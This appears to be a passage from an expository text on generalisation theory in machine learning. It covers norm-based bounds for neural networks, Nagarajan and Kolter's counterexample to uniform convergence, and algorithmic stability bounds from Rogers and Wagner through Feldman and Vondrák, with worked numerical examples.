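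The proof extends the union bound to infinitely many networks by using one representative for networks whose outputs on the training inputs differ by less than a small tolerance. The logarithm of the number of representatives then takes the place of ln K. Replacing a weight matrix with its representative causes a small error in that layer's output, and each later layer can magnify the error by a factor of up to its s_i. When the product of the s_i is large, the representatives therefore have to be closer together, so more of them are needed. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 3 contribute a factor of 59,049 to the bound.

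The formula above divides C by θ because margins alone depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound containing only the margin would therefore be invalid, since anyone could shrink it by scaling up the weights. C doubles along with the margins, so the ratio stays the same.

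Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested their measure on AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The margins of the two networks looked alike until they were divided by the norms, after which the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins. Measures of the whole function class do not capture this difference. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes, the normalised margins with true labels were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100.

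But the values are enormous. Li and Xu computed this measure for fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The generalisation gap was about two percentage points at every width, while the measure was about 3 × 10^15 for the narrowest network and 1.5 × 10^16 for the widest. These values are roughly a million times the VC estimates for the same networks, which use the parameter count instead of norms.

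Norms can grow with width as well as with depth. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm of a hidden layer grows with width mainly because the norm of its random starting weights does, while the distance that training moves the weights shrinks. They therefore proved a bound for two-layer networks that uses the distance from the starting weights, and it fell with width in their experiments. The bound still contains a term of order √(h/n), for h hidden units and n training examples, but they suspect this term is an artefact of the proof.

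Smaller norms don't reliably mean lower test error, either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a *kernel method*, a linear model on a fixed transformation of the inputs, and chose the solution with the smallest norm. With raw pixels, the norm was about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a preprocessing step that extracts edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%.

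### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound could still help explain generalisation if it shrank at the right rate as the training set grew. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, reports that norm-based bounds often don't. The main experiment trained fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits, updating the weights after each example. Training stopped once the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

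The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least like n^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew like n. When Nagarajan and Kolter put these values into the 2017 bound and a related one from 2018, the bounds rose at least like n^0.68, because their numerators grew much faster than the √n in their denominators. From 128 to 32,768 examples, these exponents imply that the error became about eleven times smaller and the bound more than forty times larger. The simple VC bound shrinks like n^(−0.5), since its numerator contains only the depth and width.

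The result depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds did shrink, like n^(−0.23), while the test error shrank like n^(−0.44). With the training set fixed at 16,384 digits, reducing the batch size raised the bounds about a hundredfold, although the test error fell slightly. They suggest that smaller batches make the updates noisier, which moves the weights further without increasing the error on new data. Even with the margin threshold θ raised to the median margin, which already makes the training-error term 0.5, the bounds still grew like n^0.48.

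### A classifier for which uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example in which no choice of norm gives a good bound. It is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few *signal* coordinates, which equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It also has a much larger number D of *noise* coordinates, which are random, independent of the label, and have a total squared length of about 32.

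Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the n noise vectors, each with the sign of its label. The classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label, is positive if the answer is right. It has the following values:

- For a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The new noise is independent of the stored noise, so their product is close to zero if D is much larger than n. With D = 10,000n, its standard deviation is about 0.3. The classifier is almost always right.
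- For a training example, the noise also matches its own copy inside the weights and contributes about 32. The total is about 36.
- For a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Let S be the training set and S′ the same set with all its noise reversed. The classifier trained on S has a population risk near 0 but an average error near 1 on S′. The noise is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so S′ is exactly as probable a training set as S.

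A uniform bound must hold for every model in the class at once, on all datasets except a share δ, and the excluded datasets are the same for every model. If δ is at most 1/4, then at most a quarter of the datasets S are excluded and at most another quarter have an excluded S′, so both S and S′ remain for at least half of all datasets S. For nearly all of those, the classifier trained on S belongs to the class and misclassifies every point in S′. The uniform bound therefore has to be close to 1.

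The argument still holds if the class contains only classifiers that this training procedure produces, all with population risk close to 0. Therefore, no further restriction of the class, by norms or anything else, can make a uniform bound useful. The length of the weight vector also grows as about 6√n, so a standard bound proportional to that length divided by √n does not shrink as n grows.

The theorem covers only bounds that limit the gap in both directions. The gap on S′ is in the harmless direction, because the classifier does worse on that dataset than on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques do bound both directions and are hard to make one-sided. Their result also does not apply to training with explicit regularisation.

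To see whether ordinary networks behave the same way, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives an equally probable dataset, and the network got all of these points wrong. Its decision boundary was well placed on average but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple rule with many tiny irregularities, which ruin uniform bounds but hardly affect predictions on new data. They proved that uniform convergence fails for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with exponential units and fixed hidden-layer weights, but their evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments on artificial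 data.

### Whether deep learning needs a new theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain the random-label results, but disputes the common conclusion that these results are peculiar to neural networks or beyond existing theory.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise exactly, yet it gives a sensible curve on structured data because it uses high powers only if lower powers cannot fit the data. A *Gaussian process*, a classical method for fitting functions, reproduces the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. It fits every training label, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels become random. Wilson argues that large models generalise because they can represent almost anything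 but favour simple solutions.

On this view, the figure of 14.9 comes from giving every model an equal share of δ, which is avoidable. If the shares are unequal but fixed in advance, the union bound for a model h contains ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln K, where P(h) is the fraction of δ assigned to h. Giving simple models larger shares then makes the bound smaller whenever training finds one of them. A later section reports the values of such bounds on real networks.

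This answers the random-label puzzle, because a network that has memorised noise needs a long description and so gets a large bound. It doesn't remove the linear counterexample. Nagarajan and Kolter's result also covers bounds that have a different value for each model, so the weighted union bound is nearly vacuous in their construction too. Deleting the noise weights would give a simple classifier with a good bound, but that bound wouldn't apply to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that bounds for compressed or randomised networks succeed for a similar reason, since those changes may remove the original network's irregularities. Wilson's case is strongest for networks that compress well, and how much of a trained network's behaviour survives compression has to be measured.

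### What a useful bound has to do

These failures suggest that a bound should not depend on the number of parameters, which can rise while the generalisation gap falls, or on norms that grow with the training set, since they can cancel the benefit of more data. Nagarajan and Kolter also ask that a bound be small, shrink with more data as fast as the test error does, and grow with the share of random labels. It should also hold for the network that training returned, without compressing it or adding noise. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all these requirements.

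Progress since then has been partial. Li and Xu propose a measure that counts the directions that each layer's signals actually use. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million as their networks grew from 20 to 110 layers, which is the right trend. But dividing 2.6 million by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root still gives about 7, before any constants.

A bound also needs to exclude the models that training never returns, and Nagarajan and Kolter's example shows that shrinking the class is not always enough. They suggest algorithmic stability as an alternative. Stability compares the models that one algorithm produces from two nearly identical training sets, so the proof never has to cover a classifier's error on an unrelated dataset such as S′. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of algorithm matters. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew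 weights at random until the training loss was low, and got networks that generalised about as well as ones trained by SGD. In any case, the algorithm cannot be the whole explanation, because in the random-label experiments the same procedure with the same settings produced a generalisation gap of 0.14 on true labels and 0.90 on random ones. A bound that is small for the first network therefore has to depend on the data as well.

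## Algorithmic stability and the average gap

A training procedure is stable if changing one training example barely changes the losses of the model it returns. Researchers first used this idea in the 1970s to study classifiers for which counting the possible models gives no useful bound. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, can produce any labelling of any set of distinct inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite.

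### Nearest neighbours and the deleted example

The training error of a nearest-neighbour rule is usually zero, which makes it useless as an estimate of the population risk. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, therefore studied the *leave-one-out error*, the average error over all n examples when each is tested with a rule trained on the other n − 1. For rules that look only at the k closest training examples, they proved that the mean squared difference between this estimate and the population risk is at most A/n, where the constant A depends only on k and the number of classes.

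A simpler version of the bound shows the role of stability. *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) bounds the mean squared difference by 1/n plus six times the probability that deleting one training example changes the rule's decision on a new input. Deleting an example can change the decision only if that example is among the k nearest to the new input, which has probability k/n, so the bound is (1 + 6k)/n. With five neighbours and 10,000 examples this is 0.0031, so the typical difference is at most about 0.056, whatever the dimension of the inputs. Devroye and Wagner's bound on the probability of a large difference shrinks exponentially with n, but it depends on the input dimension, and they did not know whether it had to.

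Later that year, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) extended the mean-square argument to every *symmetric* rule, meaning one that ignores the order of its examples. One such rule classifies a new input by a vote among the training examples within distance r of it. If r is smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, the vote at each training input includes only its own example, so the training error is zero whatever the population risk, as with the lookup table that stores coin flips.

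The leave-one-out error can also be a poor estimate of the population risk. If r is so large that every example votes, the rule is a plain majority vote. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and exactly half of them are ones. Deleting any example puts its class in the minority, so the rule misclassifies every deleted example. The leave-one-out error is then 1, while the population risk is 0.5. With 100 examples, this happens for 8% of training sets.

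In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Bousquet and Elisseeff turned these arguments into a general method. They bounded the gap for both the training error and the leave-one-out error, and introduced a stronger condition, uniform stability, which gives much better bounds for single training sets. They also showed that many common algorithms that penalise large weights are uniformly stable.

### Which change, and at which point

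Let S be the training set z₁, …, zₙ, let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns, and let ℓ(A(S), z) be the loss of that model on example z. Write S^∖i for the training set without zᵢ, and S^(i) for the training set with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′ᵢ from the same distribution. An algorithm has *uniform stability* γ if

$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|\le\gamma$$

for every training set S, every position i, every replacement z′ᵢ and every test point z. Other definitions relax some part of this.

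| Notion | Change to the training set | Where the losses are compared | Training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | replace or remove one example | any point | worst case |
| Hypothesis stability | remove one example | a fresh example | average |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | remove one example | the removed example | average |
| Error stability | remove one example | population risk | worst case |
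| On-average stability | replace one example | the incoming example | average, keeping the sign |

Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability by how much any loss can change when one training example is removed. If no removal changes any loss by more than c, then no replacement changes any loss by more than 2c, because a replacement takes the algorithm from S to S^∖i and from there to S^(i). Stability under replacement does not imply stability under removal. If a rule always predicts a pass when n is even and a fail when n is odd, its predictions stay the same after any replacement but reverse after every removal. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, warn that removal and replacement notions are in general not comparable, and that small changes in a definition can greatly change its strength.

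For the same kind of change to the training set, uniform stability implies all the other forms of stability, since a worst case is at least as large as an average. Hypothesis stability limits the average change in population risk. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that it implies error stability, but their definition of error stability limits the change for every training set, and the change can be large for a few training sets even when the average is small.

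Hypothesis stability alone does not bound the on-average replace-one change, because it compares losses only at fresh examples, while the on-average notion compares them at an example that one of the two models has trained on. Comparing both models with the one trained on S^∖i again shows that the on-average change is at most the sum of hypothesis stability and pointwise hypothesis stability.

### The average gap equals the average replace-one change

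The central result about the average gap is an identity that needs only a change of names. Draw a training set S and, independently, n fresh examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ. The model A(S) has never seen z′ᵢ, so its expected loss there is its expected population risk. This is true for each i, and so for the average:

$$E[R(A(S))]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[\ell(A(S),z'_i)\big].$$

The empirical risk is the average loss on the examples that the model has seen:

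$$E[\hat R(A(S))]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[\ell(A(S),z_i)\big].$$

Now swap the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swap cannot change an expected value. It turns the training set S into S^(i) and the training example zᵢ into z′ᵢ, which now belongs to the training set:

$$E\big[\ell(A(S),z_i)\big]=E\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z'_i)\big].$$

Substituting this into the expression for the empirical risk and subtracting gives

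$$E[R-\hat R]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E\big[\ell(A(S),z'_i)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z'_i)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the on-average stability of the algorithm. Each term compares a model trained without z′ᵢ with one trained on it. Uniform stability keeps each difference between −γ and γ, so the average gap is at most γ in absolute value.

The number of parameters does not appear in the proof, because the proof uses the model only through its losses. The model could have infinitely many weights, or none, as with nearest neighbours. As Zhao notes, the proof also needs no concentration inequality, so it does not require a maximum loss M. It does require independent draws from one distribution, since otherwise swapping the names could change the expected value.

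The identity holds in a small example. Suppose each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model is a single number w, and the loss is (w − z)². The algorithm returns the average of the n training examples. With n = 100, the expected population risk is 0.2525 and the expected training loss is 0.2475, a gap of 0.005. Replacing one example moves w by at most 0.01, and the expected change in loss at the incoming example is also 0.005. The largest possible change in loss at any point, γ, is just under 0.02, about four times the average gap.

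An algorithm that ignores its data and always predicts a pass has γ = 0 and an average gap of 0, however often it is wrong. Large gaps of opposite sign could also cancel in the average, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this cancellation is limited when the algorithm minimises the training loss. Such an algorithm does at least as well on the training set as the fixed model with the lowest population risk in the class, whose training loss is close to its population risk. The algorithm's training loss can therefore rarely be much higher than its population risk. For an exact minimiser, the average absolute gap is at most the absolute value of the average gap plus 2M/√n. For an error rate, where M = 1, the added term is 0.02 with 10,000 examples.

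### The lookup table has the worst possible constant

Suppose the lookup table of coin-flip labels has stored a number x with label 1. Its loss on that pair is 0. If the stored pair is replaced with one containing a different number, the table outputs 0 for x, as it does for any number it has not stored, and the loss becomes 1. Therefore γ = 1, the largest possible value when losses lie between 0 and 1.

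The table that has stored the incoming example is always right on it, and the table that hasn't is wrong half the time. The on-average change is therefore 0.5, which equals the table's generalisation gap.

Its hypothesis stability, by contrast, is almost perfect. A fresh input almost never matches the deleted entry, so the deletion almost never changes the loss there. This is why Rogers and Wagner could work with the leave-one-out error. The table's leave-one-out error is about 0.5, which is close to its true error, while its training error is 0. An algorithm can therefore be very stable at fresh points even when its training error is a useless estimate of its true error.

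The identity also limits how well a stable algorithm can fit noisy data. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong, in both the training data and new data. Then no classifier can have a population risk below 0.1. An algorithm that fits every training label has a training error of 0, so its average gap, and therefore γ, is at least 0.1. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise accounts for.

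### A penalty on large weights

An empirical risk minimiser can be unstable because its training loss may be nearly flat around the minimum, so that a tiny change in the data moves the minimum a long way. Suppose the examples are again 0 or 1, but the loss is |w − z|. With 10,000 examples, the minimiser is w = 1 if 5,001 of them are ones and w = 0 if 4,999 are. At an exact tie, every value between 0 and 1 is equally good. If the algorithm picks 0 in that case, replacing one example can move w from 0 to 1, so γ = 1.

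The standard remedy is to penalise large weights. Assume that the loss is convex in the weights w and that its slope is at most G. The algorithm minimises

$$F_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w,z_i)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average loss is convex, so all the curvature we need comes from the penalty. It makes F_S *strongly convex*: if w is the minimiser, then any other point v satisfies F_S(v) ≥ F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖². The valley can no longer be flat at the bottom.

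Let S′ be the training set with zᵢ replaced by z′, let v be the minimiser for S′, and let D be the distance ‖v − w‖. Strong convexity applies to both objectives:

$$F_S(v)-F_S(w)\ge\frac\lambda2D^2,\qquad F_{S'}(w)-F_{S'}(v)\ge\frac\lambda2D^2.$$

Add these inequalities. The penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 examples that S and S′ share. Only the losses on the swapped examples remain:

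$$\lambda D^2\le\frac1n\big[\ell(v,z_i)-\ell(w,z_i)\big]+\frac1n\big[\ell(w,z')-\ell(v,z')\big]\le\frac{2GD}{n}.$$

The last step uses the limit on the slope, by which no loss can differ by more than GD between w and v. Dividing by λD gives D ≤ 2G/(λn). The loss at any test point therefore changes by at most G times this distance:

$$\gamma\le\frac{2G^2}{\lambda n}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the curvature of only one objective and get 4G²/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example and write the penalty as λ‖w‖², so their result has a different form, but it converts to the same 2G²/(λn). They prove it for kernel methods, where the model can have infinitely many parameters.

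Setting λ = 1/√n gives γ ≤ 2G²/√n, which is 0.02 for 10,000 examples and G = 1. The loss |w − z| attains this bound. When 5,000 examples are ones, the penalised minimiser is w = 0. Replacing a zero with a one moves it to w = 0.02, which raises the loss on a test point of 0 by exactly 0.02. Without the penalty, the same replacement moved w to 1.

A larger penalty makes training more stable, but the trained model fits the data less well. If 6,000 of the 10,000 examples are ones, w = 1 has the lowest possible training loss, 0.40.

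| λ | Minimiser w | Training loss | Bound on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |

Up to λ = 0.2, the penalty does not raise the training loss here, because the majority is clear. Larger values of λ pull w towards 0, and the training loss approaches 0.60, the loss of a model that does not use the data.

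In general, compare the algorithm's choice with any fixed weight vector w* of length B. The algorithm minimises the penalised objective, so its training loss is at most that of w* plus (λ/2)B². Adding the bound on the average gap gives

$$E[R(A(S))]\le R(w^*)+\frac{\lambda B^2}{2}+\frac{2G^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The best λ is 2G/(B√n), which makes the two extra terms equal and their sum 2GB/√n. For G = 1, B = 5 and 10,000 examples, the best λ is 0.004 and the extra terms add up to 0.10. With λ = 0.01, they would be 0.125 and 0.02, for a total of 0.145. The number of parameters doesn't appear, but G or B may grow with it. If good predictions need a long weight vector, the extra terms become large.

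The proof requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and a neural network's loss isn't. For such a loss, the penalty guarantees a strongly convex objective, with a single minimum, only if λ is large enough to outweigh the loss's most negative curvature. With a smaller λ there may be several minima, and replacing one training example can move the algorithm's solution from one to another.

### Classifiers judged by their error rate

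Uniform stability is nearly useless for a deterministic classifier whose loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Replacing one training example changes the loss at any point by either 0 or 1 in size, so γ can only be 0 or 1. If γ is 0, no replacement changes whether the classifier is right at any point. Since n replacements can turn any training set into any other, the algorithm must then return the same classifier for every training set, so it learns nothing.

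This difficulty arises even when the learner only has to decide whether to predict 0 or 1, an example that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take from Samuel Kutin and Partha Niyogi. A majority vote is the natural choice, and its average gap on 10,000 fair coin flips is only about 0.004. Replacing one example can reverse the vote only when the ones and zeros are almost exactly balanced, which happens for about 1.6% of training sets. But uniform stability must hold for every training set, so γ = 1. It would still be 1 if the coin landed on 1 nine times out of ten and a balanced training set practically never occurred.

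Bousquet and Elisseeff fix this by replacing the 0–1 loss with a *margin loss*, which requires a classifier that produces a score whose sign gives the predicted class. If the sign is wrong, the loss is 1. If the sign is right, the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the size of the score grows from 0 to θ, and stays at 0 for larger scores. The margin loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. Its slope is at most 1/θ, so if replacing a training example changes no score by more than s, the margin loss has γ ≤ s/θ.

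One classifier of this kind is the *support vector machine*, which minimises a convex loss on the scores plus a penalty on the weights. In the linear version with inputs of length at most 1, G is 1. The weights therefore move by at most 2/(λn) when one example changes, and so does every score. This gives

$$\text{average error rate}\le\text{average training margin loss}+\frac{2}{\lambda\theta n}.$$

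With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, the last term is 0.02 for θ = 1 and 0.2 for θ = 0.1. A larger θ makes this term smaller, but more correct training answers then count as partial errors because their scores are not large enough.

The other fix is to let the classifier guess at random. Let w be the probability of predicting 1. The chance of a wrong guess is then |w − z|, which is the loss in the penalty example. Changing one example can move majority voting from w = 0 to w = 1, but it moves the penalised w by at most 2/(λn). The expected 0–1 loss of the random guess therefore has γ ≤ 0.02 for λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, although each single guess is still either right or wrong. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) gives formal definitions and bounds for algorithms that make random choices, as SGD does.

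Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a much more general result of this type. Take any collection of models, such as all networks of one architecture, and fix a reference probability distribution over them before seeing the data. The algorithm then chooses a new distribution, which minimises

$$\text{average training loss of a model drawn from it}+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}.$$

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. To make a prediction, the algorithm draws a model from the new distribution. Removing an example changes the expected loss at any point by at most M²/(λn), so replacing one changes it by at most 2M²/(λn). The loss doesn't need to be convex in the weights, because the average loss is linear in the probabilities assigned to the models. For an error rate with λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, γ is again at most 0.02 for a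 network of any size.

Stability can again raise the training loss. Suppose the reference distribution gives a total probability P to models with a training loss of at most ε. The algorithm could restrict the reference distribution to those models, which would make the KL term ln(1/P). The training loss of its actual choice is therefore at most ε + λ ln(1/P). With λ = 0.01 and P = one in a million, the extra loss is at most 0.14. But if good weight settings are so rare that P is e^(−1000), the bound on the extra loss is 10, which is useless for an error rate that can't exceed 1. The stability parameter γ does not depend on the number of parameters, but this bound can, since P may shrink rapidly as a network gains weights.

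## Bounds that hold for almost every training set

Uniform stability limits the average gap to γ, but the gap on a single training set can be much larger. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) point out in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* that Markov's inequality cannot turn this average into a bound for single training sets, because it needs a nonnegative quantity and the gap can be negative. Even if the gap were never negative, the inequality would only bound it by γ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and γ/δ is 2 for γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.01. A useful bound has to show that the gap is rarely far from its average.

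### McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's proof fails on the training data because all n losses depend on the same trained model. McDiarmid's inequality avoids this problem by treating the whole gap as a single function of the n examples, which are still independent. Let f be any function of z₁, …, zₙ, and suppose that replacing zᵢ never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then, for any t > 0,

$$P\big(f-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2}\right).$$

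*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) credits a 1989 survey by Colin McDiarmid with making the method popular.

In the proof, we reveal the examples one at a time. Before we see any data, the best forecast of f is its average, E[f]. After each example we update the forecast by averaging f over the examples still to come, and after the last one the forecast equals f. The difference f − E[f] is therefore the sum of the n revisions D₁, …, Dₙ.

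Suppose we have seen the first i − 1 examples. The next revision, Dᵢ, has mean zero, because the previous forecast already averaged over every value that zᵢ might take. Its possible values also span an interval no wider than cᵢ. Two different values of zᵢ lead to forecasts at most cᵢ apart, since the remaining examples have the same distribution in both cases. These are the two conditions of Hoeffding's lemma, so

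$$E\big[e^{sD_i}\,\big|\,z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}\big]\le e^{s^2c_i^2/8}.$$

The revisions are not independent, but we can still bound the expected value of the product one factor at a time. With the first n − 1 examples held fixed, only the last factor varies, and the lemma bounds its expected value by a constant. We then do the same for each earlier factor, working back to the first. The exponential moment of f − E[f] is therefore at most exp(s²Σcᵢ²/8), and Markov's inequality with s = 4t/Σcᵢ² completes the proof, as it did for Hoeffding's inequality.

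If f is the average loss of a fixed model, each cᵢ is M/n, and McDiarmid's inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. A cruder proof, which uses only that Dᵢ lies between −cᵢ and cᵢ, allows an interval of width 2cᵢ, which makes the exponent four times smaller.

### The gap of a uniformly stable algorithm

McDiarmid's inequality requires a bound on how much the gap can change when one training example is replaced. The replacement changes the loss at every fresh point by at most γ, so it changes the population risk by at most γ. The n − 1 unchanged examples contribute at most γ in total to the change in the empirical risk, and the replaced example contributes at most M/n, because its loss changes by at most M. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + M/n.

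McDiarmid's inequality with cᵢ = 2γ + M/n, together with the bound of γ on the average gap, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R-\hat R\le\gamma+(2n\gamma+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 result. Their published version has 2γ and 4nγ in place of γ and 2nγ, because they measure stability by removing an example. If an algorithm ignores its data, γ is 0 and the formula becomes the one-sided held-out-test bound.

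When γ is about M/n, the bound is only about three times as large as the one from a held-out test. For example, with M = 1, n = 10,000, γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05, compared with 0.015 for the test. But the term 2nγ grows with n unless γ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. If M = 1 and γ = 1/√n, the bound approaches √(2 ln(1/δ)) as n grows, which is 3.0 at δ = 0.01.

Many useful algorithms are in this range. For the penalised minimiser from the previous section, with γ = 0.02 and 10,000 examples, the formula above gives 6.1. Feldman and Vondrák note that for penalised minimisers and gradient descent on smooth convex losses, the settings with the best expected loss have γ of order 1/√n. The bound was therefore vacuous for the best-tuned versions of these algorithms.

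### Why the true fluctuations are smaller

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the largest possible change in the gap when one training example is replaced, 2γ + M/n. This allows for a replacement that raises the population risk by γ and lowers the training losses by γ, and for n such changes that reinforce each other. In practice the population risk and the training risk tend to move together. If a replacement raises the loss by γ at every point, both risks rise by about γ and the gap barely changes.

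Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, turn this observation into a calculation. For each i, take the model trained with zᵢ swapped for a fresh example z′ᵢ, and compare its population risk with its loss on zᵢ, which it has never seen:

$$g_i=E_{z_i'}\Big[R\big(A(S^{(i)})\big)-\ell\big(A(S^{(i)}),z_i\big)\Big].$$

By uniform stability, swapping one example changes each of the two losses by at most γ, so the gap differs from the average of the gᵢ by at most 2γ. The gᵢ are much easier to handle than the original losses:

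- Averaged over zᵢ alone, gᵢ is zero, whatever the other examples are, because zᵢ is a fresh test point for that model.
- Replacing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.
- No gᵢ exceeds M in size.

If the gᵢ did not depend on the other examples at all, they would be independent and Hoeffding's inequality would apply. As it is, they are only weakly dependent. Two of them, gᵢ and gⱼ, can be correlated only to the extent that gᵢ depends on zⱼ and gⱼ depends on zᵢ. Each dependence is worth at most 2γ, so the expected value of gᵢgⱼ is at most 4γ². Expanding the square of the average of the gᵢ gives n(n − 1) such products and n squares of size at most M², so

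$$E\Big[\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i\Big)^2\Big]\le4\gamma^2+\frac{M^2}{n}.$$

Adding the error of 2γ, with the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², gives

$$E\big[(R-\hat R)^2\big]\le16\gamma^2+\frac{2M^2}{n}.$$

Feldman and Vondrák (2018) first proved this bound in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, using a very similar argument. With γ = 1/√n and M = 1, it limits the typical gap to about 4.2/√n, while McDiarmid's inequality allows fluctuations that do not shrink as n grows.

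Chebyshev's inequality turns the second moment into a bound for single training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √((16γ² + 2M²/n)/δ) in either direction. This is ten times the typical gap at δ = 0.01 and a thousand times at δ = 10⁻⁶, because δ is no longer inside a logarithm.

Very small values of δ matter when people use the same data many times. To compare 1,000 hyperparameter settings with an overall δ of 0.01 using the union bound, each guarantee must hold with δ = 0.00001. Most of the work since 2018 has therefore aimed at bounds that depend on δ through ln(1/δ) and depend on γ as mildly as the second moment does.

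### From √γ to γ log n

The first such bound, also from Feldman and Vondrák in 2018, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R-\hat R\le8\sqrt{\Big(2M\gamma+\frac{M^2}{n}\Big)\ln\frac8\delta}.$$

The proof considers training on m independent datasets and then choosing one whose gap is close to the largest. The choice is randomised with a method from differential privacy (techniques for computing statistics without exposing any one person's data), so that a single example barely affects it. Training and choosing together are then stable, so the chosen gap is small on average. The largest of the m gaps is therefore also small on average, and a single gap can be much larger than that average only with probability of about 1/m.

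Their 2019 paper gives a shorter proof of the same rate. It splits the training set into blocks of n′ examples, so the gap is the average of the gaps on the blocks. With all examples outside a block held fixed, the algorithm is still γ-stable as a function of the block, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of order γ√n′ + M/√n′ on the block's gap. Shorter blocks reduce the first term but increase the second, and the sum is smallest at n′ = M/γ, where it equals 2√(Mγ).

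This improvement matters for the penalised minimiser. With a bound of order √γ, the best choice of penalty leaves the model's population risk about n^(−1/3) above the best possible, whereas the optimal rate is n^(−1/2). With a million examples, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Feldman and Vondrák closed most of this difference in 2019. After moving to a smaller block, they subtract the mean of the losses and cut off values outside a narrower range, which stability makes rare. Repeating the two steps about log n times gives

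$$|R-\hat R|\le c\left(\gamma\ln n\,\ln\frac n\delta+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where c is a fixed constant. Up to logarithms, an algorithm with γ of order 1/√n now has the same guarantee as one that ignores its data. For penalised minimisers of convex losses, this confirmed a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the population risk is within about 1/√n of the best possible with high probability, not only on average.

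Bousquet and colleagues then replaced ln(n/δ) with ln(1/δ) and made the proof much shorter. They work with *moments*. The p-th moment of a random quantity X, written ‖X‖ₚ, is the p-th root of the expected value of |X|ᵖ, and larger values of p give more weight to rare, large values of X. Markov's inequality, applied to |X|ᵖ, gives

$$P\big(|X|\ge e\,\|X\|_p\big)\le e^{-p}.$$

Choosing p = ln(1/δ) therefore turns a bound on the p-th moment into one that holds with probability 1 − δ.

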